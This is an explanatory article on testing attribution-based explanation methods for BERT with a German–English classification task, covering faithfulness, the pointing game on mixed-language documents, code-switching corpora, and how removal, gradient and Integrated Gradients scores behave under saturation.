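# Telling German from English as a test of explanation methods for Transformer models

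## Why test an explanation method on a task anyone can solve?

An explanation method is a procedure for finding which parts of the input, the training data or the model led to a given output. Researchers have published dozens of them for neural networks, and different methods often give different results for the same prediction. One way to test a method is to train a network on a task where anyone can see the right evidence, such as telling German sentences from English ones, and check whether the explanation points to that evidence. A task like this, where the designer fixes the evidence for each label in advance, is called a known-answer task.

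### From text to a probability

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model of that name, a Transformer neural network still commonly used to classify text. BERT splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, so it splits a rare word into several pieces. It also adds an extra token, which stands for no word, to the start of every text. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of the model) that encodes the token and its position. In each of the twelve layers that follow, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the text, to the left and to the right.

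Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developers mask 15 per cent of the tokens in a large body of unlabelled text (for BERT, 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia) and adjust the model's weights until it fills the gaps well. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task with labelled examples. All 110 million weights may change at this stage, but only a small matrix $W$, with one row for each label, is new. If $C$ is the final vector of the extra token at the front, the class probabilities are

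$$\text{softmax}(C W^{T}),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For German and English, $W$ has 2 × 768 = 1,536 entries. Suppose a sentence gets a score of 4 for German and −1 for English. The probability of German is then $e^{4}/(e^{4}+e^{-1})$, or about 0.993.

The model's decision depends entirely on $C$, but nobody can simply read off from $C$ which words led to it. By the last layer, each of the 768 numbers in $C$ mixes contributions from every token in the text, and none of them corresponds to a word. The vectors of the other tokens don't reliably show what led to the decision either, because information can be present in the model without affecting its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Behrendt and colleagues that those vectors and the earlier layers hold useful information that is missing from $C$.

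### Four families of method

Most explanation methods give every token an attribution score, a number representing how much it contributed to the predicted class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for one prediction over the features of the input. For the sentence *Der Bericht ist kurz* ("The report is short"), a method might give 0.5 to *Der*, 0.3 to *ist*, and 0.1 each to *Bericht* and *kurz*, where a positive score counts in favour of German and a negative score would count against it.

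Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, distinguish four families of explanation method for Transformers and test one method from each. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the class score with respect to the input, which measures how much the score would change if a token's vector shifted slightly. Their example, Integrated Gradients, averages this derivative over a series of inputs that runs from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to the real text. Perturbation-based methods mask or delete tokens and record the effect on the output. LIME does this many times for a single text, fits a linear model to the results, and uses the model's weights as the tokens' scores.

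Attention-based methods start from the attention weights, which determine how much each token's vector takes in from the others. GlobEnc combines these weights with the sizes of the vectors and the other operations in each layer, then combines the results across layers. In prototype-based methods, the model learns a set of points in its internal space, called prototypes, and classifies a text by its distance to them. These methods don't give word scores. ProtoTEx explains a classification by showing the user the training examples nearest to the relevant prototypes.

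The choice of explanation method matters because different methods can contradict each other. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a film review that a BERT model classified by sentiment. One gradient method gives the token *eastwood* the highest score, another gradient method and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model has tied certain names to good reviews could find that suspicion supported or refuted, depending on the method. Such disagreement isn't unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

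Some of this disagreement doesn't mean that a method is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the input with, so two methods with different assumptions measure slightly different things. But this does little to help someone who wants to know whether the model relied on *eastwood*.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

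The explanation that looks best may not reflect what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation looks to a person and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects what the model used. Recent surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keep both definitions, and *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) adds that a faithful explanation must identify evidence with a causal link to the prediction.

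Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show that an explanation can help people make better decisions even if it reflects nothing of what the model did. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights help people because the nicer-looking ones go with the correct answers.

A program with a German dictionary could highlight every German word in a text without using the classifier. Its output would look perfect even if the classifier relied only on the full stop. A faithful explanation of that classifier would highlight only the full stop, which most readers would dismiss as a malfunction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated a similar problem with images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and got pictures strikingly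 similar to the heat maps of some well-known explanation methods.

Faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties, but they are not opposed. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compares methods on sentiment analysis, intent detection and topic labelling and concludes that a method can do well on both. However, GPT-4 supplied the "human" explanations, so the study's measure of plausibility reflects human judgement only indirectly.

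### Three places to look for the fault

Böck and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a real task, recognising counter speech, meaning replies that push back against hateful posts. The model reached 72.7 per cent accuracy on YouTube comments, where chance is 50 per cent. It reached 86.2 per cent on Twitter replies, but 130 of the 152 test replies are counter speech, according to the class counts in an earlier thesis, *Comparing Explainability Concepts for Transformer-based Language Models* (Böck, 2023). A program that always answered "counter speech" would therefore score 85.5 per cent, with only one fewer correct answer than BERT.

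The researchers then deleted the tokens with the highest attribution scores, one at a time. If those tokens mattered, the probability of the predicted class should fall. The median change was around zero for LIME, Integrated Gradients and GlobEnc, and with the last two the probability often rose.

Several things could have gone wrong, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The methods may have picked the wrong tokens, or the model may have learned no stable pattern for them to find. The data are also open to doubt, since one of the sample replies that the thesis prints under the label "counter speech" is a string of insults. Böck and colleagues point out that the deletion itself may mislead, because a second swearword can carry the meaning of the deleted one, a fragment of a split word can stay behind, and a text with words missing differs from the texts the model trained on.

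Explanations can also look plausible when the data is faulty. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) sketches such a case for users of its software library. A developer examines an emotion classifier that keeps making mistakes, although the highlighted words look plausible. The mistakes arise because two data sources use different numbers for the same emotions.

The underlying problem is that nobody knows which input features are important to the model, which Yang (2019) calls a lack of ground truth in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Asking people to mark the important words does not solve this. Jacovi and Goldberg object that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need it, and that human-made answer keys reflect human ideas of what the model *should* use. Using such keys shifts the test back towards measuring plausibility.

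A strange explanation can be the fault of the model, the data or the explanation method. An easy task is meant to rule out the first two. If the classifier gets almost every sentence right and the labels cannot be wrong, neither a weak model nor bad data is a likely cause, which leaves the method.

But Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to that argument, because a right answer does not prove that the model used the intended evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, note that a network can recognise a square by its corners alone. In one of their experiments, they placed the evidence both in the centre and at the edge of an image, and the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge.

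Researchers can make sure which features a model uses by making the task more artificial. Bastings and colleagues insert invented tokens that determine the label, then confirm that a model trained with those tokens scores close to 100 per cent on test texts labelled by them, while a model trained without them scores 50 per cent. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) goes further and reassigns labels, so that the original features lose predictive power and the model has to rely on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand instead of training it. With ordinary German and English text, we can strongly expect the model to go by the words, but it could also tell the languages apart by a stray difference in punctuation between the two sets of files.

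### What a failure is worth, and a pass

A sanity check is a test that any sound explanation method should pass, though passing does little to show that a method is sound. Adebayo and colleagues brought the term into this field with a test that replaces a model's learned weights with random ones. The heat maps from one method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed, so they depended little on what the model had learned.

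Zhang and colleagues put the asymmetry formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, $A$ an attribution method, $D$ the data, $M$ a measure of faithfulness and $\gamma$ the lowest acceptable value. The method is faithful across the class if

$$M(A(f, D), f, D) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

A German–English classifier is only one model. It refutes the claim if it yields a value below $\gamma$, but a value above $\gamma$ leaves the claim untested for every other model.

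The prediction that the scores for a trained classifier will fall on the German words assumes both that the explanation method is faithful and that the classifier used those words. If the scores fall elsewhere, at least one assumption is false, but refuting the method takes further evidence about which. Zhang and colleagues don't need the second assumption because they built the network themselves.

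Critics have questioned this logic in two opposite ways. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass the randomisation test once the researchers redesign the task to remove confounding factors. The necessary condition may then be too weak to separate one method from another, and the same method can pass on one task and fail on another. Jacovi and Goldberg object instead that failures are too easy to produce. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two must diverge on some input, and anyone who looks for a counter-example will find one. They ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

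This second complaint is weaker against an easy task than against a contrived one. A miss on one odd sentence would mean little, but if a method regularly misses on thousands of ordinary sentences, for a classifier that is almost never wrong, the model's complexity doesn't excuse the method. The share of misses is also a graded measure, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg want.

### Why languages

Language identification suits the purpose because plenty of labelled text already exists. Böck took 2,111,448 German and 1,948,874 English sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The YouTube set has 13,922 comments and the Twitter set 1,513 replies. Each Europarl sentence is labelled by the file it is in, so the labels don't depend on annotators, who can disagree about what counts as hateful. Böck chose the corpus to obtain, in the thesis's words, "a maximally easy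 classification dataset".

A model should reach high accuracy, because almost every sentence longer than a few words contains a common word such as *der*, *und* or *nicht* in German, or *the*, *and* or *not* in English. These words also make the explanation easy to check. A German and an English dictionary are enough to tell which language most tokens belong to, apart from names, numbers, punctuation and the few words, such as *in* and *die*, that exist in both.

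The abundance of evidence makes explanations harder to test. A German sentence of twenty words may contain fifteen that would each identify the language, and the model needs only one of them. Worse, a method that picked words at random from an all-German sentence would pick German evidence nearly every time. Exposing such a method requires a text that contains both languages.

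## How do you build and score a German–English check?

To build and score the check, the designer chooses a corpus, trains a classifier on it, confirms that the classifier is accurate, decides which tokens count as right evidence, scores the explanations against those tokens, and compares the result with the score random highlighting would get. Training the classifier is routine. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which tokens count and working out the score for random highlighting.

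### Corpus, classifier and answer key

The German and English sentences should come from the same kind of source, so that language is the main difference between the two classes. Europarl works fairly well because its text in both languages comes from the same parliament, although the topics can still differ. The designer sets some sentences aside for testing and fine-tunes BERT on the rest. The choice of vocabulary affects the scoring, since a vocabulary built for English splits many German words into several pieces.

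Accuracy on the held-out sentences should be close to 100 per cent, because the answer key only holds for sentences the classifier labels correctly. If it labels a German sentence as English, nobody knows in advance which tokens should score highest. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) tests attribution methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and builds its test texts only from sentences the classifier already labels correctly.

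The answer key can follow an origin rule or a dictionary rule. The origin rule gives every token the label of the sentence it came from, so the full stop of a German sentence counts as German. The dictionary rule counts only words of a language as evidence for it, so full stops, numbers and most names count for neither language. The origin rule needs no extra work, but the dictionary rule is closer to what people mean by evidence that a text is German.

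### Why pure sentences cannot expose a bad method

The sentence *Der Bericht wurde gestern mit großer Mehrheit angenommen.* ("The report was adopted yesterday by a large majority.") has eight German words and a full stop. If each is one token, a method that picks a token at random lands on a German word 89 per cent of the time. Under the origin rule, the random method scores 100 per cent, the same as a flawless method. Testing on thousands of such sentences makes the two methods' average scores more precise but doesn't move them apart.

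One way to build the check is to join German and English sentences into mixed-language documents. Another is to keep each text in one language but include many tokens, such as numbers, that belong to neither language.

### The pointing game

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) devised the mixed-document test in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. Their classifiers sorted posts from 20 internet newsgroups by topic, and Yelp reviews of businesses by whether they were positive or negative. They did not use language identification or Transformers.

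They split the test texts into sentences, shuffled them and joined them again ten at a time. A hybrid review might therefore contain six sentences from positive reviews and four from negative ones. The classifier then labelled each hybrid, and each explanation method scored its words for the predicted class. If $X$ is the hybrid document, $\phi$ the explanation method and $f(X)$ the predicted class, the score for one document is

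$$\text{hit}(\phi, X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y(X, \text{rmax}(X, \phi)) = f(X) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{rmax}(X, \phi)$ is the position of the highest-scored word, and $y(X, t)$ is the label of the document that the word at position $t$ came from. In a German–English version, $y(X, t)$ is the language of the sentence that contains the word. A method gets a hit when its top word comes from a text of the predicted class. Its pointing-game accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of documents. The name comes from computer vision, where the method has to point to the right region of an image.

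The researchers discarded hybrids that did not contain the predicted class, since no word in them could give a hit. This removed under 0.1 per cent of the reviews but 14 to 20 per cent of the newsgroup posts, where the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary posts was only 70.5 to 73.5 per cent. The problem cannot arise in a German–English check, because there are only two languages to predict and each document contains both.

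### What chance is worth

Random pointing scored between 66 and 70 per cent on the two-class Yelp task, above the 50 per cent one might expect, because a classifier tends to choose the class that supplies most of the text. The same happens with languages. Suppose a document has ten sentences of equal length, each German or English with equal probability, and the classifier chooses the majority language. The larger group contains 6.23 sentences on average, so random pointing scores about 62 per cent. Yelp's figure is higher, probably because one class is more common than the other.

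On the 20 newsgroups, random pointing scored only 19 to 22 per cent, so a method that scores 70 per cent is far better than random there but barely better on Yelp.

Mariotti and colleagues avoid the majority problem by building test texts, which they call mosaics, with half of the sentences from one target class and half from outside it. They explain the target class whether or not the classifier predicts it for the mosaic. A designer could likewise use the same mixed document twice, explaining "German" once and "English" once, with a chance level near 50 per cent both times. A method fails the check if it highlights the same words in both cases.

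### What Poerner and colleagues found

The researchers trained five networks for each of the two tasks. Two were recurrent networks (a GRU and an LSTM), which process a text word by word. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns, and the other two combined these ideas. The networks classified between 95.4 and 96.5 per cent of ordinary Yelp reviews correctly. The researchers then compared twenty variants of explanation methods on about 7,550 hybrid reviews and more than 3,000 hybrid posts.

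Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each unit contributed. DeepLIFT does the same for the difference between the scores for the real text and a neutral baseline. LIMSSE, which the researchers introduced, is a form of LIME that runs the classifier on 3,000 random snippets of one to six words.

The table shows accuracies from Poerner and colleagues in per cent, as ranges across networks. The last column is from a separate grammar test.

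| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 61–70 | 25–79 | 19–63 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 77–88 | 59–89 | 56–81 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied likewise | 84–90 | 60–89 | 78–90 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 61–87 | 54–82 | 79–81 |
| LRP | 84–92 | 79–89 | 86–91 |
| DeepLIFT | 85–94 | 78–89 | 85–91 |
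| LIMSSE | 91–94 | 83–89 | 62–67 |
| Random pointing | 66–70 | 19–22 | 27 |

Scoring words by the length of the gradient vector worked roughly as well as random pointing on Yelp. A length is never negative, so this method cannot distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from one that opposes it, which the researchers suspect is why it did badly. In a German–English document, an English word can greatly lower the probability of "German", and a method without signs would highlight that word as if it were evidence for German.

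Deleting single words scored 61 per cent on the CNN, below the random baseline of 66. Poerner and colleagues note that such methods can miss relevant words when others provide the same evidence. This redundancy is very common in language identification.

Mixed documents only test for short clues, so a grammar test is also included. Four recurrent networks received the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the right evidence is the subject, *link*, although *editor* is closer to the verb. The networks were right in at least 98.5 per cent of cases. The table shows how often each method ranked the subject highest when the prediction was correct.

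LIMSSE was the best method overall on the hybrid documents. On verb agreement it did no better than a rule that always picks the last word before the verb, which scored 66 to 67 per cent. LIMSSE's snippets are too short to contain both a distant subject and the words around its verb. German–English classification is more like the hybrid document task, since one word is often enough to decide it.

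Poerner and colleagues warn against reading too much into the absolute accuracies. A positive review may contain complaints and will almost certainly contain neutral sentences, so a word from a positive review can be poor evidence of a positive opinion. They argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. The design works better for languages than for opinions, because a sentence from a German speech is nearly always entirely German.

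### A worked example

Suppose the classifier labels the text *der Bericht wurde angenommen and the debate closed* as German. An attribution method returns these scores for that class:

| der | Bericht | wurde | angenommen | and | the | debate | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The highest score is on the German word *Bericht*, which counts as a hit in the pointing game. The four German words receive 70 per cent of the score mass (0.70 out of 1.00). Chance is 50 per cent for both measures because four of the eight words are German.

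A single hit is weak evidence, because random pointing would be right half the time. Over 200 documents, random pointing would usually score between 43 and 57 per cent. Over 2,000 documents, the range narrows to between 48 and 52 per cent, so even a small advantage over chance would be detectable.

For non-negative scores $\phi_t$, the score mass on the right language is

$$\text{mass}(\phi, X) = \frac{\sum_{t:\, y(X,t) = f(X)} \phi_t}{\sum_{t} \phi_t}.$$

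The two measures can give different results. If the German words had scores of 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and each English word had 0.15, the top word would still be German. The method would score a hit in the pointing game with only 40 per cent of the mass on German words. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the pointing game ignores everything except the top word, so an explanation with a few clear highlights can get the same result as one with highlights all over the text. It makes sense to report both measures.

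### Scores with a minus sign

Many methods give negative scores to words that count against a class. In a text classified as German, the English words should have them. Mariotti and colleagues count a positive score on the target class as right, and so too a negative score on the other class. With negative scores counted by their size, their measure is

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN},$$

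where $TP$ and $FN$ are the positive and negative scores in sentences of the target class, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the positive and negative scores in the other sentences.

Suppose the English scores in the example were really −0.02, −0.20, 0.05 and −0.03. Then only the 0.05 on *debate* is in the wrong place, and the result rises from 70 to 95 per cent. Dropping the minus signs before scoring would therefore make a nearly perfect explanation look mediocre.

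Mariotti and colleagues also divide each sentence's scores by its number of tokens. Without this step, if a German sentence of twelve tokens were joined to an English one of six, a method that spread its scores evenly would give the German sentence two thirds of the total. Dividing by length returns the chance level to 50 per cent. The alternative is to keep the original scores and calculate the chance level separately for each document.

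The designer must also decide which output to explain. If $s_G$ and $s_E$ are the classifier's scores for German and English, softmax gives

$$p(\text{German}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_G - s_E)}}.$$

The predicted probability of German depends only on the difference between the German score $s_G$ and the English score $s_E$. Scores of 4 and −1 give the same probability as scores of 0 and −5, so a network can learn to recognise German by lowering the English score. A method that explains $s_G$ alone would then miss that evidence. Poerner and colleagues think this probably explains why LRP and DeepLIFT did less well on Yelp with some of their networks. Explaining $s_G - s_E$ avoids the problem. It also makes every word's score for English the exact negative of its score for German, at least for methods whose scores add up across outputs, as gradients do.

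This test also works for explanations that aren't scores. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) adapted the pointing game to Anchor, a method that returns rules such as "if the text contains this word, the detector will usually classify it as machine-generated". The words in a rule aren't ranked, so the researchers scored each rule by the share of its words that came from the right class. A rule for German containing *der*, *wurde* and *the* would score two thirds. Two of the three detectors in their study were fine-tuned Transformers, and their hybrid documents combined sentences written by people with sentences written by ChatGPT. Across their tests of faithfulness, which also included deleting words, SHAP, another attribution method, did better than LIME and Anchor.

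### Neutral tokens in pure sentences

A designer can test a method without mixing languages by using German sentences that contain numbers. Adding eight numbers to the nine-token sentence about the report means that only eight of its seventeen tokens are German words, so the chance level falls from 89 to 47 per cent. Real sentences that already contain many figures, such as lines from a budget debate, are better because the classifier has seen texts like them.

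Names are riskier to count as neutral. Poerner and colleagues found that the surname *Kolstad* occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. One explanation method marked the name as relevant in such a post, but the human annotator did not. The method was probably right that the network used the name. A German surname could be just as useful to a language classifier, so scoring it as neutral might penalise a faithful explanation.

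Some numbers also indicate a language. Osmelak and Wintner (2023) label *90er* as German and *90s* as English in *The Denglisch Corpus of German-English Code-Switching*. Plain digits are less likely to indicate the language, although German and English swap the comma and the point in large numbers and decimals.

The neutral-token test can show that a method separates relevant words from irrelevant ones, but not that it separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, because a German sentence with numbers contains no evidence for English. For example, the length of the gradient vector might pass this test easily, since German words affect the output and numbers mostly don't, and then fail on a document that mixes German and English.

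### Shared words, word pieces and punctuation

Some spellings exist in both languages, such as *die* (a German article), *war* ("was") and *hat* ("has"). You can't tell which language these words belong to from a dictionary, but you usually can from the sentence around them. Since BERT's token vectors reflect their context, *die* before a German noun may also be real evidence for German. It is reasonable to label shared words by the sentence they came from, then repeat the scoring without them to see whether they affect the ranking of the methods.

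Word pieces cause more trouble, because the same explanation can count as a hit or a miss depending on how you combine their scores. In the worked example, suppose BERT splits *Bericht* into *Ber* and *icht*, with scores of 0.17 and 0.18, and *angenommen* into *angen* and *ommen*, with 0.10 each. If you score the pieces separately, the highest-scored token is *the*, at 0.20, and the hit becomes a miss. Adding the pieces of each word gives *Bericht* 0.35 and restores the hit. Averaging them gives *Bericht* 0.175 and *angenommen* 0.10, both below *the*, so the result is a miss again.

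Adding the scores of a word's pieces seems natural when scores are meant to sum to the model's output. But it also favours long words, because a word of five pieces gets the sum of five scores. If German compounds split more often than English words, even random scores will tend to favour German. The evaluator can correct for this by shuffling the method's scores among the tokens of each document and putting the shuffled scores through the same steps. This gives the right chance level for whichever rule the evaluator chose, provided they chose it before seeing the results.

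The origin rule and the dictionary rule differ most on punctuation. A classifier might have learned that German and English files use different quotation marks. An explanation that highlights a German quotation mark would then be faithful, but only the origin rule would count it as a hit. Scoring under both rules takes little extra work. A large gap between the results means that the explanation is highlighting tokens that belong to no language, and the evaluator should check whether the classifier really uses them.

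The evaluator also needs a rule for the tokens BERT adds. Mariotti and colleagues put a separator between the sentences of a mosaic and ignore the scores on all such tokens, since they are only part of the structure. This is sensible, but the evaluator should report what share of the total score these tokens receive. If separators receive 90 per cent, a good result on the remaining 10 per cent is a poor basis for recommending the method.

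### A classifier that has never seen a mixed text

Training a classifier on single-language sentences doesn't ensure that it behaves sensibly on text that is half German and half English. The mixed-document test assumes that the classifier answers "German" because of the German part. This assumption is fairly mild when the document mixes whole sentences. Poerner and colleagues point out that each sentence in a hybrid document is still grammatical, even if the document as a whole makes no sense, whereas tests that delete words produce broken sentences. The example about the report is harsher than their design because it switches language mid-sentence.

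The designer can check the assumption on the classifier before using any explanation method. Replacing English sentences with German ones, one at a time, should raise the probability of German, while changing the order of the sentences should make little difference. If order does matter, the classifier might always rely on the opening sentence. An explanation method that always highlights the opening words would then score close to 100 per cent without having found anything. Random sentence order doesn't remove this danger, so the evaluator should add a baseline that always picks the first word, as Poerner and colleagues did with one that always picks the word before the verb.

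*Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019) describes another way to guard against odd behaviour. The test mixes the facts relevant to a question with unrelated facts and keeps only the questions that the model still answers correctly. A document that is half German has no correct label, so the same filter requires an uneven mixture. With three German sentences and one English sentence of equal length, the designer can keep the documents that the classifier labels as German, but the chance level rises to 75 per cent.

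If the classifier were trained on mixed documents, they would no longer be unlike its training data, but the task would also change. The classifier would have to learn which language makes up more of the text, and a single *der* would no longer be enough to determine the answer. It seems better to keep the simple classifier and discard documents on which it behaves strangely.

### Texts that people mixed themselves

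People who speak both German and English often switch between them, which linguists call code-switching. Corpora of code-switched text provide naturally mixed documents with a language label on each word.

Osmelak and Wintner collected comments from German-language sections of Reddit and labelled 950 of them by hand. These contain about 75,000 tokens, of which 40 per cent are English, 40 per cent German and 17 per cent neutral, mainly punctuation and numbers. The remaining few per cent are hard cases. Names and other words that both languages share have separate labels, as do words that combine the two, such as *Pushnachrichten* ("push notifications"), so an evaluator can leave these out or score them separately. Only one person did the labelling, so there is no measure of how often a second annotator would have disagreed.

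The same corpus has an automatically labelled part with over 5 million tokens. The automatic labels matched the human labels on 96.5 per cent of tokens, but the program found only 19 per cent of the words that combine both languages. The smaller, human-labelled part is better for testing explanation methods, because a wrong label would lower the score of a method that was right.

*The TongueSwitcher Corpus of German-English Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2023) provides automatically labeled tweets for training and development, and a human-annotated test set. Where a word mixes both languages, the corpus labels its parts separately, which would help with BERT's word pieces. It also includes a separate set for words like *die* that look the same in both languages. Access to the data is restricted. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (2025) starts from 27.5 million raw tweets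 from that project and labels every word automatically, so it offers a large amount of data but less certain labels.

Natural mixtures remove the artificial joins, but Reddit slang, like language mixing, will be new to a classifier trained on parliamentary speeches. If an explanation method does badly on these mixtures, the evaluator cannot tell whether the mixing or the slang is responsible. Training the classifier on purely German and purely English comments from the same site would help separate the two effects.

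Many natural switches consist of one English word in an otherwise German sentence. In a twenty-word sentence of this kind, a randomly chosen word is German 95 per cent of the time, so explaining the class "German" has much the same weakness as testing on pure sentences. If the method explains the class "English" instead, only one word is right, and a random choice finds it 5 per cent of the time.

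## What should each kind of method show on this task?

Before anyone runs an explanation method on BERT, it helps to know what the method returns when nothing goes wrong. A classifier with one number per token is simple enough to work this out by hand. Give every German token the input value $x_i = 1$ and every English token $x_i = -1$, let 0 stand for a missing token, and add the values up:

$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i, \qquad p(\text{German}) = \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F}}.$$

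$F$ is the log-odds of German, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of German to the probability of English. In BERT it corresponds to the difference $s_G - s_E$. An empty text has log-odds of 0, so its probability of being German is 0.5. A German sentence of ten tokens has log-odds of 10 and a probability of 0.99995. A text with six German and four English tokens has log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.881.

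The right explanation of "German" gives the German tokens equal positive scores and the English tokens negative scores. Token removal, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LIME all give exactly 1 for each German token and −1 for each English token if they explain the log-odds. If they explain the probability, their scores for the same German token can differ by a factor of a thousand.

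### Removing one token

The simplest method runs the classifier with and without a token and takes the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $f$ is the output to explain and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, use a variant called blank-out, which replaces the token with a marker for an unknown word and measures the change in the probability of the correct class.

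In the ten-token German sentence, removing one token lowers the log-odds from 10 to 9 but the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.99988, a drop of 0.00008. In the mixed text, removing a German token lowers the probability by 0.150, and removing an English one raises it by 0.072. Removing a German token lowers the log-odds by the same amount in both texts, but the drop in probability is almost 2,000 times larger in the mixed text.

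This is saturation, where the model is so certain that losing one piece of evidence barely changes its output. It is very common in language identification, because the other nine German words provide the same evidence as the missing one. In a German sentence of twenty tokens, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1 both before and after the removal, so every token scores zero.

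The same effect spoils deletion tests, which evaluate an explanation by deleting its highest-scored tokens and measuring how far the probability falls. Suppose a sentence has ten German words and ten numbers, and the numbers have the value 0. A perfect explanation ranks the German words first. Deleting its top three tokens lowers the probability to 0.9991, while deleting three random tokens lowers it to 0.9997 on average. To two decimal places, neither deletion changes the probability, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the perfect explanation is useless.

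The deletion test works on the text with six German and four English tokens. Deleting the three highest-scored tokens lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.269, while deleting three random tokens lowers it to 0.729 on average. Measuring the log-odds also fixes the problem in the sentence with numbers, where deleting the tokens that the perfect explanation scores highest lowers the log-odds by 3, compared with an average of 1.5 for random deletion.

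### Gradient times input

Gradient-based methods need no deletions. They measure how fast the output changes as a token's input changes, and one common version multiplies that slope by the input itself:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In BERT, $x_i$ is a vector of 768 numbers, so the method multiplies each number by its own slope and adds up the products. The multiplication matters because in the toy classifier the slope of the log-odds is 1 for every token, German or English, and only the factor $x_i$ makes the English tokens' scores negative. A method that keeps just the size of the gradient cannot distinguish the two languages, which is consistent with its poor results in the tests by Poerner and colleagues.

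The slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.105 in the mixed text and 0.00005 in the German sentence. Saturation therefore affects gradients just as it affects removal.

Switching to log-odds fixes this in the toy example but not necessarily in a real network, whose inner layers can also flatten out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives the input a score of zero even though it alone produced the output. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as a well-known problem of gradient times input, which can give even important features a score of zero.

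### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid that failure. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, for text usually a zero vector in place of every token, and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up the slopes on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. In the toy, the slope of the log-odds is 1 all along the path, so each German token gets 1. For the probability, the integral works out as

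$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\sigma(F) - 0.5}{F}.$$

Each token of the German sentence gets a score of (0.99995 − 0.5)/10, or about 0.05, so the ten scores add up to the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.99995. In the mixed text, each German token scores 0.190 and each English token scores −0.190.

Integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem because it includes gradients from the early, steep part of the path. For the German sentence, 90 per cent of the rise in probability happens in the first 30 per cent of the path. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines whether these steep regions dominate the result in trained networks, and how gradients from the flat region affect the scores.

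Even in the toy, the calculation can be inaccurate, because a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five steps, at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each German token gets 0.025, half the right value, because the first step is already past the steepest part. With fifty steps it gets 0.0475. Completeness makes the error easy to detect, since the scores should add up to 0.49995 and with five steps they add up to only 0.251. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 as the usual number of steps.

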